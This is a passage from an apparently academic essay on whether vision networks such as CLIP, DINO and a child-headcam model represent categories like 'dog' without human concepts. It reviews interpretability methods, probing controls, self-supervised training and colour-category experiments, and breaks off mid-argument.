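*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to look inside a network for a category the researcher has chosen. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" score, the researcher collects pictures of striped things, sometimes as few as 30, and a set of random pictures. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations at some layer. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the striped examples.

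The next step is to find out what happens to the zebra score when the activations move slightly in that direction. If $f(x)$ is the layer's response to image $x$ and $h_k$ is the score that the rest of the network gives to class $k$, the sensitivity is

$$S_k(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_k(f(x) + \epsilon v) - h_k(f(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_k(f(x)) \cdot v$$

Suppose a layer has two units, the gradient of the zebra score is (2, −1), and $v$ is (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity is 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so a small step towards "striped" raises the zebra score. Kim and colleagues report the share of images in the class with positive sensitivity. If it is positive for 90 of 100 zebra images, the result is 0.9. This share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so a direction that hardly affects the zebra score could also get 0.9.

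Even a set of random pictures produces a vector, so to filter out meaningless ones, Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random pictures and kept a result only if the scores differed consistently from 0.5. In one layer, this test ruled out an apparent link between zebras and dots but not the link between zebras and stripes. They also found that red mattered for fire engines and arms for dumbbells. In one network, the class "apron" was sensitive to a direction learned from pictures of women.

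Kim and colleagues also tested their sensitivity scores on a case where they roughly knew the answer. They trained four networks on pictures of cabs, cucumbers and zebras with a word written on each picture, and varied how often the word was wrong. They then removed the words to see how much each network had relied on them. The sensitivity scores agreed well with the results. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs, and for cucumbers they relied on it more as the words became less reliable. When 50 people tried to judge the same thing from maps of important pixels, they were right only 52% of the time, which is about the rate expected by chance.

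The method can detect what a network depends on, at least in a simple case, but researchers name each direction after the pictures they used to learn it. Kim and colleagues learned a "CEO" direction from pictures of chief executives and used it to sort pictures of stripes, and the top three showed pinstripes. The direction may well have followed the cloth of business suits, a feature that merely accompanies the category.

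### Units that respond to faces, drawings and names

Most of the features described so far could depend on shapes and textures that members of a category share. In 2005 neuroscientists reported human brain cells whose responses do not seem to depend on visual similarity alone. According to Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, one cell fired for pictures of the actress Halle Berry as Catwoman, drawings of her and her written name, but not for other famous actors.

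Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found units in CLIP that respond to the same subject in photographs, drawings and writing. One responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, comic-book drawings of him and an image of the word "spider". For comparison, they chose a unit from an older network that responds to people's faces in photographs but responds little to drawings of faces or to writing. CLIP also has units for emotions, regions of the world and seasons. A yellow unit responds to the colour and to the written words "banana" and "lemon".

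Every CLIP model that Goh and colleagues examined had a unit for Donald Trump. They labelled about 650 images that activated it to different degrees. Over 90% of the images that activated it most strongly, at more than 30 standard deviations above zero, had to do with Trump. This figure doesn't measure how often the unit fails to respond to images of him. The unit responded more weakly to pictures of his associates Mike Pence and Steve Bannon.

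This breadth leads some people to speak of concepts. A photograph of Spider-Man and the printed word "spider" have no shape in common, so a single response to both seems to be about the subject rather than its appearance. Rodrigo Quian Quiroga, who led the brain study, described his results as "the far end of the transformation from metric, visual shapes to conceptual" information. Quilty-Dunn reasoned similarly about previews that persist when the word "apple" changes to a picture of one.

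But CLIP's training gives a simpler explanation. Its vision side learned to match images with captions, and a picture of Spider-Man and a picture of the word "spider" are both likely to have "spider" in their captions, so a unit that responds to both helps predict the caption. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* warns that calling these "concept neurons" might lead people to read too much into them, and compares them to topics. This seems right for the Trump unit, which also responds to Pence. Pence belongs to the topic of Trump, but a predicate that applied to both men would be the wrong one for thinking about either.

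Some units respond to odd mixtures of topics. Goh and colleagues judged that, in a sample of 50 units, 76% had a clear interpretation and 18% responded to several unrelated things. One of CLIP's units responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. Most people CLIP can recognise have no unit of their own. OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* reports that CLIP could often tell that a photograph was taken in San Francisco, although the researchers found no unit for the city and no simple combination of units such as "California" and "city".

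### Sparse autoencoders and current encoders

If one unit responds to several things and one category is spread over many units, a list of units is the wrong place to look. Much recent work uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite another network's activations as a combination of a few features from a long list. A vector $z$ of 768 activations might become a list $a$ of 6,000 feature strengths, nearly all of them zero. In the standard version,

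$$a = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e z + b_e), \qquad \hat{z} = W_d\, a + b_d$$

where ReLU changes negative numbers to zero, the $W$s are matrices and the $b$s are vectors. The autoencoder learns all of these by making the following sum as small as possible:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert z - \hat{z} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |a_i|$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones. The second term penalises the use of features, and the researcher chooses its weight $\lambda$. Each column of $W_d$ is a direction in the encoder's activations, and the sparse autoencoder finds these directions without examples of what they should stand for.

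The choice of $\lambda$ affects which categories the autoencoder finds. Suppose that using a feature for dog collars at strength 1 would lower the reconstruction error by 0.05. With $\lambda$ at 0.01, the feature adds a penalty of only 0.01, so using it lowers the total loss. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.1 makes the penalty larger than the reduction in error, so the autoencoder won't use the feature, even though the vision encoder's activations are the same in both cases.

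In 2025 Mateusz Pach and colleagues reported that sparse autoencoders learn "monosemantic" features, which respond to a single kind of thing, in models trained on images and text. *CFM* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the vector of each image patch in CLIP's final layer, so that a feature can be traced to a place in the picture, such as a dog's ear. The paper uses a variant that learns features at several levels of detail, and reports that the features are consistent and well named. But it first adjusts the patch vectors using DINO, a family of encoders trained on images alone, so some of the localisation may come from DINO rather than CLIP.

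*Concepts from Representations* (2026) still uses an outside model, one that handles both images and text, to name the features found in CLIP. A language model then gives high scores only to features that are visible, help to tell classes apart and are not shortcuts such as backgrounds. Discarding the low-scoring features makes sense for building a classifier that people can follow, but it makes the remaining list a poor guide to what is in CLIP. For example, the filter is designed to remove a feature for kitchen floors, even if CLIP partly relies on it to recognise dogs.

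Counts of active features are difficult to compare between encoders. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which pairs vision encoders with language models, counted about 5 active features per image for CLIP, compared with about 9 for DINOv2 and about 8 for I-JEPA, which both learn from images alone. The paper interprets this as DINOv2 and I-JEPA activating more concepts per image. That is one explanation, but the count also depends on how the features were learned and how heavily using them was penalised.

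A more basic worry is that the features may not belong to the encoder at all. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) cites a paper by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose whose title states its finding, that sparse autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features. If this holds for vision encoders, a dog feature that appears in one autoencoder but not another is partly a product of the autoencoder. A feature that appears in many autoencoders would be better evidence that the encoder itself contains it. Researchers are also checking the features against human labels, as in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which again raises the question of whose labels to use.

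### Links between features in different layers

A feature in a late layer is built from earlier ones, and tracing this process can show what makes up a network's response to a category. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) did this for classes such as "tow truck" in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*. They cut 50 pictures of each class into segments that the network treats as similar, ran each segment through the network separately, and grouped the activations into clusters. The centre of each cluster is a feature, which people can interpret by looking at the cluster's segments.

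Kowal and colleagues adapted the method of Kim and colleagues to link a feature in one layer to a feature in a later layer. They learned a direction for the earlier feature, then calculated whether a small step along it would bring the later layer's activations closer to the centre of the later feature's cluster. The strength of the link is the share of segments for which the step would do this. In one network, features for wheels and asphalt both fed into a later feature for wheels on a road.

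In three networks of different designs, the number of features for a class rose to about 20 roughly a third of the way through the network and fell to about two near the end. Usually one of the last two covered the object and the other its background, so a road with trees contributed strongly to the score for "tow truck", along with the truck itself. Someone who saw only the final score would have no reason to suspect this, and someone who found only the truck feature might conclude that the network relied on the truck alone.

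### Carrying information about a category

These methods are often said to show what a network represents, which can mean several things. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, proposes three criteria for language models that suit vision networks equally well. As *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) explains, she requires that a pattern of activations carry information about a property, that the system use that information, and that the pattern could in principle misrepresent the property.

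The information requirement is the easiest to meet. Smoke carries information about fire, and *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) describes probing as a way to test whether activations carry information in the same sense. But the pixels of a photograph already carry all the information about dogs that the network will get from it. A successful probe is therefore interesting only if it identifies the category more easily from the activations than from the pixels. How easily it does so depends on the probe, since a powerful enough one could learn to recognise dogs by itself.

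John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced control tasks in 2019 to deal with this problem in language models. In a version for images, suppose the photographs show 200 kinds of animal. The researcher tosses a coin for each kind, so that otters might count as "yes" and badgers as "no". No network has any reason to group animals in this way, so a probe can succeed only by memorising the coin tosses. The researcher then compares its accuracy on the real task, such as telling dogs from other animals, with its accuracy on the random one:

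$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy}_{\text{real}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{control}}$$

A large probe that scores 96% on dogs and 91% on the coin-toss labels has a selectivity of only 5 points, so its accuracy on dogs may come mostly from what the probe itself learned in training. A simpler probe that scores 94% and 58% is slightly less accurate but gives much better evidence about the network. The repeated runs of Kim and colleagues similarly help to exclude directions whose apparent effect depends on which random pictures the classifier was given.

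Another safeguard is to compare the activations with a simpler baseline. *Conditional probing* (2021) measures how much usable information a representation has beyond that baseline. If a probe can pick out 80% of the dog photographs from their average colour, because so many show brown animals on grass, the method measures how much better it does when it also gets the activations.

Even simple probes can do more of the work than they seem to. In a concept bottleneck model, researchers insert a layer whose outputs are scores for named categories, such as "has a tail", and a final linear layer then classifies the image from those scores. It would be natural to take high accuracy as a sign that the scores mean what their names suggest. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, proved that it isn't. Suppose the encoder produces $d$ activations, and the inserted layer replaces them with $k$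 random mixtures. For any linear classifier on the original activations, with weights $w$, there is one on the mixtures whose expected squared error $E$ in copying its output satisfies

$$E \le \lambda_{\max}\left(1 - \frac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{for } k < d, \qquad E = 0 \quad \text{for } k \ge d$$

Here $\lambda_{\max}$ is the variance of the activations in the direction in which they vary most. With 768 activations and 384 random mixtures, the bound is half of $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w \rVert^2$. With 768 mixtures there is no error, because the activations can be recovered from 768 random mixtures of them, and the final layer can learn to undo the mixing. A researcher could name the mixtures "has a tail" or "barks", and the model would classify just as well.

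Srivastava and colleagues recommend judging such models by their accuracy when each decision can depend on only a few categories, such as five, which makes random scores much less useful. Goh and colleagues had done something similar with CLIP, classifying photographs into the standard 1,000 categories using an average of three units per category. The right answer was among the top five 56.4% of the time, which is poor by modern standards but far better than units unrelated to the categories would achieve.

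### Using that information

To show that a network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and see whether the output changes. Goh and colleagues gave CLIP a blank image and raised the activity of a unit that seemed to represent part of an emotion. The score for the corresponding emotion word went up. Nothing in the blank image could have raised the score, so this is direct evidence that CLIP uses such units to match images to words.

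Kowal and colleagues weakened features instead. If $q$ is the centre of a cluster, they replaced the activations $z$ with

$$z - \epsilon\, \frac{q}{\lVert q \rVert}$$

and increased $\epsilon$ step by step. They did this for 50 classes, suppressing one randomly chosen feature at each of four layers. Accuracy fell faster than when they subtracted random directions, in every network they tested.

This supports the claim that the networks use the features, but random directions are a weak comparison. The centre of a cluster, unlike most random directions, points towards activations that the network often produces. Subtracting almost any common pattern might therefore do more damage than subtracting a random direction, whatever category the pattern belonged to. It would be more convincing to subtract an equally strong cat feature and show that the "dog" score falls less than when the dog feature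 is subtracted.

Kim and colleagues' method also provides evidence about whether a network uses a feature, since it calculates how the output would respond to a small change in the activations. This evidence is weaker than that from an actual intervention, because the response to a very small change may not reliably predict what happens when a feature is removed completely.

### Getting the category wrong

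Harding's remaining criterion is that a feature must be able to misrepresent. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), she includes it because representing something correctly should explain a system's successes, and misrepresenting it should explain its failures. That paper leaves the criterion out because it holds that representation and misrepresentation alone explain nothing. The criterion seems worth keeping for vision networks, since it distinguishes a feature that stands for dogs from one that can never be wrong because it just varies with whatever activates it.

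CLIP makes some striking errors because it can read. Goh and colleagues took a photograph of a chihuahua, which CLIP had classified correctly, and printed the word "pizza" on it eight times. The probability of "pizza" rose to 83.7%, and that of "chihuahua" fell from 17.5% to 1.5%. Printing "trash" on photographs made CLIP classify 95.4% of them as waste containers. OpenAI also reports that adding dollar signs to a photograph of a dog could make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, because a unit for finance responds to both dollar signs and piggy banks.

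If the finance unit stands for the topic of money, its response to the dollar signs is correct, and the dog is mistaken for a piggy bank only when a later step treats money as evidence of one. Similarly, a picture with "pizza" written all over it might well have a caption about pizza, so the response could be correct by the standard of CLIP's training. It is wrong by the standard of the 1,000 categories, which other researchers drew up for a different purpose. To say that the unit itself is mistaken, one needs a reason to think that it stands for the food alone, rather than for either the food or its name.

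Kim and colleagues describe a medical case with the same difficulty. A network graded eye disease from photographs of the retina and often graded mild cases as moderate. Its "mild" score was sensitive to a direction for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with more severe disease. This helps explain the errors, and the doctor they consulted said she would like to tell the network to give aneurysms less weight in mild cases. But the direction may have detected aneurysms accurately, since a network can also make mistakes by giving an accurate feature the wrong weight.

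A better candidate comes from Kowal and colleagues, who traced how a network classified a tricycle as a rickshaw. The network encoded the wheels and handlebars as it typically does for tricycles. From the second layer they examined, however, its activations for the folding hood were closer to a feature from pictures of rickshaws. Kowal and colleagues say only that this may have caused the error. They did not test this, which they could have done by moving the hood's activations back towards the tricycle feature and checking whether the answer changed to "tricycle".

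### What a match with a dataset concept establishes

The evidence is strongest that vision networks contain information about dataset concepts, the categories that people label. In encoders of quite different designs, one direction or a handful of units can separate many of these categories. There is also good evidence that networks use some of these features, although few experiments show that removing a feature affects its own category more than others. The evidence that networks misrepresent these categories consists mostly of single cases in which the error could lie elsewhere.

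The category that a researcher finds in a vision network depends on the examples and labels used to look for it. Suppose one researcher's labels include "dog" and another's include only "pet" and "wild animal". Both study the same feature in the same encoder, and the feature responds strongly to dogs, fairly strongly to cats and hardly at all to wolves. The first may report a dog feature and the second a pet feature, and each can support the claim with good accuracy and a successful intervention. They could decide between the two descriptions only by testing cases on which their labels disagree, such as cats, and the right description might be on neither researcher's list.

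## Recognition learned without category labels

Labels affect what researchers find in a network, and they can affect the network itself. When people tag training photographs "dog", they use their concept of a dog, and the network learns to sort the photographs as they did. A conceptualist could argue that such a network is a poor example of recognition without concepts because it copies the results of human thought.

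This objection would be much weaker if a network could learn to recognise dogs without labels. Training on captions removes the fixed list of categories but not the human concepts. Someone who writes "our dog asleep on the kitchen floor" has chosen what to mention, and training makes the network represent the photograph more like others whose captions mention dogs. CLIP's units that respond to both pictures and words came from this kind of training. Training on images alone is a better test because it uses no words.

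### How DINO learns from images alone

The DINO method has had several versions since 2021. Sunagad, Jesslen and Kortylewski (2026), in *Two Global Crops Suffice*, describe how the original version works:

1. The method cuts two large crops from a photograph, each covering between 32% and 100% of it, and eight small crops covering between 5% and 32%. It also makes random changes to the crops' appearance, such as altering their colours.
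2. Two copies of the same vision transformer process the crops. One copy, the "student", processes all ten, while the other, the "teacher", processes only the large ones.
3. Each copy converts its class token's vector into a long list of scores, and a softmax turns these into probabilities. The outputs have no names, and nobody decides in advance what they stand for.
4. Training adjusts the student's weights so that its probabilities for one crop come closer to the teacher's probabilities for a different crop of the same photograph.
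5. The teacher's weights then move a small step towards the student's.

If $t$ and $s$ are the two lists of scores, the student's weights change so as to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_k p^{t}_k \log p^{s}_k, \qquad p^{t} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{t-c}{\tau_t}\right), \quad p^{s} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{s}{\tau_s}\right)$$

where the temperatures $\tau_t$ and $\tau_s$ control how sharply the probabilities favour the highest scores. Suppose there are only three outputs, and the teacher gives probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 for a crop that shows the whole dog. If the student gives 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for a crop of the dog's muzzle, the loss is about 0.84. It would fall to about 0.64, its lowest possible value here, if the student's probabilities matched the teacher's.

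The two copies could also agree by giving the same output for every photograph, which would be useless. To prevent this, the method subtracts $c$, a running average of the teacher's recent scores, so that no output can dominate for all photographs.

This procedure trains the network to give similar outputs for crops of the same photograph, without any information about which photographs show the same kind of thing. A plausible explanation of why different dogs still get similar outputs is that their parts look alike. The network learns to match its output for one dog's muzzle to its output for the rest of that dog, and does the same for a second dog. Since the two muzzles look alike and get similar outputs, the two dogs tend to get similar outputs as well.

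DINOv2 adds a task that hides some patches from the student and trains the student's vectors at those positions to match the ones the teacher produces from the complete crop. In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) combined both tasks with a term that spreads the features out, and trained a network with 6.7 billion weights.

### How well categories can be read from these encoders

An encoder trained in this way has no output called "dog", so researchers need some way to read categories from its activations. One is the nearest-neighbour method, or k-NN. In the version that *Growing to See* (2026) describes, researchers store the vectors of all 1,281,167 training photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs labelled with 1,000 categories. For a new photograph, they find the stored vectors most similar to its own, perhaps the nearest 20, and take a weighted vote of their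 labels. Closer neighbours count more, so one with a similarity of 0.80 has about 2.7 times the weight of one with a similarity of 0.73.

A linear probe can succeed if some direction in the activations separates the categories, even when a photograph's nearest neighbours belong to other categories. The nearest-neighbour method is therefore a stricter test of whether the encoder itself places photographs of dogs near each other.

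A small DINO network trained by the original method reached 72.0% by nearest neighbours, according to *Procedural Core* (2026). Siméoni and colleagues report 84.6% for a shortened training run of DINOv3. With a linear probe, the fully trained DINOv3 comes very close to encoders trained on labels or captions:

| Encoder | Trained on | ImageNet | ObjectNet (difficult photographs) | iNaturalist 2021 (species) |
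|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-22B | labels | 89.5% | 74.3% | – |
| Perception Encoder | captions | 89.3% | 80.2% | 87.0% |
| SigLIP 2 | captions | 89.1% | 78.6% | 82.7% |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 87.3% | 66.4% | 86.1% |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 88.4% | 79.0% | 89.8% |

The figures for ViT-22B come from a slightly different test, so small differences from the other rows mean little. DINOv3 is about as good as the caption-trained encoders on everyday objects and better at telling species apart. A model can evidently learn to separate these categories without labels or captions.

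Training on captions affects which differences an encoder captures. *When Does Geometric View Synthesis Help Wine Label Retrieval?* (2026) tested whether encoders could match a photograph of a wine bottle to the right label. A version of SigLIP 2 succeeded for 93.2% of photographs and a small version of DINOv2 for 35.9%. The SigLIP 2 model was larger, but the gap is probably also due to its training, since wine labels differ mainly in their writing and training on captions encourages a model to read. On photographs of artworks from the Metropolitan Museum, however, Siméoni and colleagues reported a score of 55.4 for DINOv3 at finding the same artwork, compared with 13.9 for SigLIP 2. Many vases could have the caption "a vase", so training on captions does little to teach a network to distinguish them.

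An encoder trained only on images can even arrange photographs much as a language model arranges their descriptions. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) fitted a single map between the vectors of DINOv3 and those of a separately trained text encoder, using 30,000 pairs of photographs and captions. The map could rotate the vectors and drop some dimensions, but not stretch them. After mapping, the closest caption was the correct one for 53.1% of new photographs, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The pairs showed which vectors should correspond, but a map this restricted could not have created most of the structure the two encoders share.

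### Where human choices still enter

Nearest-neighbour classification and linear probes both use human labels, but Sunagad and colleagues' experiments suggest that the labels aren't the main source of their accuracy, though they can be with a powerful probe. They trained networks of the same design on the same photographs and tested them with the same labels, changing only the training task. A network trained with only the DINO loss on two large crops reached 72.4% by nearest neighbours. A network trained with only the hidden-patch task reached 1.8% by nearest neighbours and 9.4% with a linear probe. The labels therefore can't explain the difference between the networks.

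Human concepts also affect which photographs exist. People photograph dogs because dogs interest them, and they usually put the dog near the middle of the picture. This helps DINO, since two large crops of such a photograph will probably both contain part of the dog. In a photograph taken at random in a street, one crop might show a dog and the other a bus.

Researchers then select from the photographs. For DINOv3, Siméoni and colleagues started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They used DINOv2 to group these into clusters, then took a balanced sample of 1.689 billion. They also searched the 17 billion for images similar to those in chosen datasets, and added ImageNet itself. On average, one training step in ten used only ImageNet photographs. DINOv3 did not receive their labels, but people had collected those photographs category by category.

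To measure the effect of selection, Siméoni and colleagues trained separate networks on the different collections for 200,000 steps each. They found:

| Training images | ImageNet, nearest neighbours | ImageNet, linear probe | iNaturalist 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected pool | 80.1% | 84.8% | 70.1% |
| Balanced clusters | 79.4% | 85.4% | 81.3% |
| Images similar to chosen datasets | 84.0% | 86.7% | 86.0% |
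| Full mixture | 84.6% | 87.2% | 87.0% |

Human categories enter the training data most directly when images are chosen to resemble existing datasets. This selection added about four points to nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet and nearly sixteen on species recognition. Everyday objects seem to be common enough in the images people post, but anyone interested in plants and animals has to make sure the collection includes enough of them.

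DINOv3 may also have trained on some of the test photographs. According to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Siméoni and colleagues do not list all the datasets they used to search for similar images or document removing duplicates. But Web-SSL, another project that trains on images alone, took its images from a pool whose makers had removed copies of ImageNet and other test images. Its Web-DINO network, about the size of DINOv3, still reached 85.9% on ImageNet with a linear probe. A high score therefore does not require overlap with the test images, although people had assembled this pool too, originally for training on captions.

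Researchers make a different kind of choice in step 1 when they decide that cropped and recoloured versions of a photograph should count as the same. If the changes turn a brown dog slightly green, for example, the exact colour of its coat becomes less useful for matching the versions. To test how much the crops matter, Sunagad and colleagues trained a network on four versions of a single crop that differed in appearance but not in position. Nearest-neighbour accuracy fell from 72.4% to 22.4%. The network apparently learned far more from matching different regions of a photograph than from ignoring changes in colour.

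Crop size also influenced what the network learned. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was highest when both crops covered 40% of the photograph. Sunagad and colleagues also tested whether the network matched corresponding parts of different objects, such as the left ears of two dogs, and found that crops covering 60% worked best. The best crop size therefore depends on whether the researcher wants the network to learn categories or parts, and can't be determined from the photographs alone.

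These choices require much less than a concept of a dog. A rule that two regions of a photograph belong together applies equally to dogs, teapots and clouds. It resembles the assumption that most of what is in view will still be in view after a small eye movement. Evolution could have built such an assumption into an animal's visual system without giving the animal any concepts.

Giving the network information about categories made it perform worse. Sunagad and colleagues trained one network to match crops from two different photographs of the same ImageNet category. Its nearest-neighbour accuracy dropped to 31.0%, and correct matches between parts fell from 31.2% to 7.3%. DINO's success therefore does not come from a hidden substitute for labels. Networks trained directly on labels do very well, so the result doesn't mean that labels are harmful in general. All these experiments used ImageNet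 photographs, however, and Sunagad and colleagues say that the importance of each part of the method could change with larger collections.

Labelled tests also guide the design of these encoders, even though training uses no labels. Siméoni and colleagues planned to continue training as long as results on such tests improved, and they kept one change to the network partly because it raised nearest-neighbour accuracy by 0.2 points. Researchers who repeatedly keep what works on ImageNet will tend to develop methods that suit ImageNet's categories.

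### Video from a child's head

Photographers and curators have less influence over images that come from a camera on a child's head. In 2024, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues published a model that learned from about 200 hours of such video, recorded from one child between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The training set paired 600,285 frames with 37,500 utterances from adults speaking to the child. As with CLIP, training rewarded the model for matching each frame with the words that accompanied it.

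Ke, Tsutsui and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning*, asked whether this model had visual categories for things that nobody had named in its training speech, such as rugs. They showed it pictures of single objects on a white background and used CLIP to find the word that best fitted each unit's responses. To test the word "rug", for example, they took the unit that fitted it best and showed the model four pictures, only one of which contained a rug. The answer counted as correct if the unit responded most strongly to the picture of the rug.

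The model chose correctly 76.8% of the time for objects missing from the training speech, where guessing would give 25%. For objects in the training speech, it scored 79.5%, but only 36.2% when it had to use its own learned connection between words and pictures. The visual side of the model evidently separated many objects that its language side could not identify.

The most useful comparison is with a second network, trained on the same child's video by the DINO method but without the speech. It scored 78.0% on the objects missing from the speech and 77.5% on the others. Speech about an object therefore seems to have made almost no difference to whether the visual units could pick it out.

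These results have several weaknesses. Ke and colleagues could test only categories for which they found a unit, which was fewer than half of the 200 in the collection. Even a network with random weights had units that seemed to match about 28% of the categories, so some of the matches are probably accidental, and Ke and colleagues acknowledge that some labels were spurious. They also chose the units partly by how they responded to the same collection of pictures used for the test, which would favour those units. CLIP supplied the names, so reading the categories still depended on human concepts.

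Ke and colleagues point out that people learn the words missing from the speech at an average estimated age of 6.8 years, compared with 5.0 for the words in it. They take this as a sign that visual understanding comes before words. But adults naturally use easy words with a baby, so the words they leave out would tend to be words people learn late, regardless of what the network had learned.

Human choices still shaped the images. Adults furnished the home and bought the toys, and the child decided where to look. In the version with speech, the researchers also selected frames from moments when someone was talking. But nobody composed the pictures to show a particular object or sorted them by what they showed. The comparison between the two networks makes it unlikely that a network needs names to form rough visual categories like these. Finding out whether infants form them in the same way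 would require experiments on infants.

### Colour categories in a network trained on objects

A network can also learn a category that differs from the ones in its labels. In *Emergent color categorization in a neural network trained for object recognition*, de Vries, Akbarinia and colleagues (2022) studied a convolutional network trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 object categories. They asked whether it also divided colours into categories, although its task never required it to name a colour.

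Their method came from experiments on pigeons. They replaced the network's output layer with a new one and trained it to sort pictures of coloured words by colour, leaving all the other weights unchanged. The training colours came from a few narrow bands, such as six spaced evenly around the colour circle. They then tested the network on every hue and noted where its answer changed from one band to the next. Finally, they shifted all the bands slightly, trained another output layer and tested again.

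The borders between answers mostly stayed in the same places when the bands moved. If the network represented hue as a smooth scale, the borders should have moved too. De Vries and colleagues repeated this with four to nine bands and found about seven stable borders. They also simulated a network with fixed categories and one whose borders moved freely. The real network's pattern overlapped by 74% with the fixed simulation and by 48% with the free one, though it differed significantly from both.

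The researchers also checked the borders with an evolutionary algorithm. They started with 100 random sets of seven borders, then kept and recombined the sets that a new output layer could learn most quickly, over some 40 generations. The search settled on nearly the same borders, except for the one between green and turquoise. In another test, the network learned to sort 14 kinds of coloured drawings. Its accuracy stayed high when a drawing's colour changed within a category, but usually dropped steeply when the colour crossed a border.

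Ten people then did a similar task, matching a coloured disk to one of seven others. The borders between their colour categories largely agreed with the network's. Both sets of categories were narrow between red and yellow and widest around green.

The labels named objects rather than colours, but they may still have made colour categories useful to the network, since many things differ in colour, as ripe and unripe tomatoes do. To test whether the task mattered, de Vries and colleagues trained a network of the same design on the same photographs to tell natural scenes from man-made ones. This network also had some stable borders between colours, but they did not divide the colours as people do. The colours in the photographs therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although a further analysis suggested that they explain part of it.

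De Vries and colleagues present their result as support for the idea that colour categories can come from learning to see, even without communication about colour. This fits evidence that infants group colours into categories before they can talk. But unlike the network, the infants had not learned a thousand object categories from labels, so the result shows at most that object recognition is one possible source of colour categories.

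Green's alternative explanation of the infant results also applies to the network. The network's activations may change quickly at some points on the colour circle and slowly at others. A new output layer would then tend to place its borders where the activations change quickly, even if nothing in the network represented blue as a category. De Vries and colleagues' results are strong evidence that the network treats hues unevenly, in roughly the way people do, but weaker evidence that it represents colour categories.

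### Labels that change early vision

Even if labels can shape how a network responds to colour, a human case that Block describes suggests that this may not make its responses even partly conceptual. Ester and colleagues trained people to sort lines at different angles into two groups, divided at an angle that the researchers had picked arbitrarily for each person. After the training, two kinds of brain recording showed that early visual areas represented the lines as tilted further from the dividing angle than they were. Block also cites research which found that brief training can create new colour categories.

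Before the experiment, nobody had a visual category that divided lines at, say, 23 degrees. The researchers' feedback created it, and the participants may well have used a concept of "group one" while they were learning. But under Block's test, a concept must help determine what a state represents, and helping to cause the state is not enough. For example, a person who decides to spend a month in the dark will see differently afterwards, but the decision is not part of what they see.

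A conceptualist could reply that the participants were still thinking about the two groups during the recordings, so the concept may have been acting on early vision. The study as Block describes it doesn't exclude this. But *Hierarchical Summary Statistics Encoding Across Primary Visual and Posterior Parietal Cortices* reports a similar effect in mice. After the mice had learned to sort directions of motion into categories, their primary visual cortex represented each direction as closer to the centre of its category. Anyone who doubts that mice have concepts will take this to suggest that learning a category can change early vision without concepts. However, the mice used the categories to make decisions, so under Block's definition they aren't a completely clear case of learning categories without concepts.

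In a network, it is easier to separate the influence of labels during training from their use afterwards. The labels change the encoder's weights, but the encoder doesn't use them when it processes a new photograph. If a researcher deletes the output layer with its thousand categories, the encoder will respond to a photograph of a dog on a kitchen floor exactly as it did before.

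## Telling a category from the features that accompany it

An encoder that responds to the photograph of the kitchen might be responding to the dog in it, or to fur, a muzzle and four legs in their usual arrangement. Dogs and these features nearly always occur together, so a network that responds to the arrangement will get much the same results as one that responds to dogs. The more consistently the features accompany the category, the harder it is to tell which of them the network responds to.

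### Three degrees of match

Sometimes the match holds only in the training data. If every dog in a collection of photographs wears a collar, a network can learn to sort the photographs by collars. The single pixels that Malhotra and colleagues added to photographs matched the categories in this way. This case is the easiest to resolve, because a researcher can photograph dogs without collars.

A category and a cluster of low-level features match more closely if we count only the cases in which the system can recognise the category. Block raised this recognitional coextension against Siegel's argument about pine trees. For example, a face under a blanket lacks the cluster of low-level features by which people recognise faces, but people don't recognise it as a face either. Block argues from the speed of human recognition that such clusters must exist.

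A network with fixed weights computes its answer from pixel values alone, so the images it classifies as dogs share some property that one could in principle describe in terms of pixels, even if the description were long and untidy. New photographs may show that a researcher has described this property wrongly, but they can't show that it doesn't exist. To find out whether the network represents this property or the category, researchers have to look at more than which images it responds to.

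A feature matches a category most closely when neither can occur without the other. Every closed figure with three straight sides has three angles, and every one with three angles has three sides. Even so, one computer program might identify triangles by counting lines and another by counting corners. Disabling corner detection would make only the second program fail. Three lines joined end to end but left open would also separate the programs, since the first would count three lines and the second only two corners. These tests show how each program works, but they do not show that the programs represent different properties, because one could equally say that both represent triangles and differ only in how they find them.

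All three kinds of match defeat scores in the same way. Let $F(x)$ be 1 if image $x$ has one property and 0 if it doesn't, let $G(x)$ do the same for the other property, and let $h(x)$ be the network's answer. If $F(x) = G(x)$ for every image in a set $D$, then

$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[h(x) = F(x)] \;=\; \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D} \mathbf{1}[h(x) = G(x)]$$

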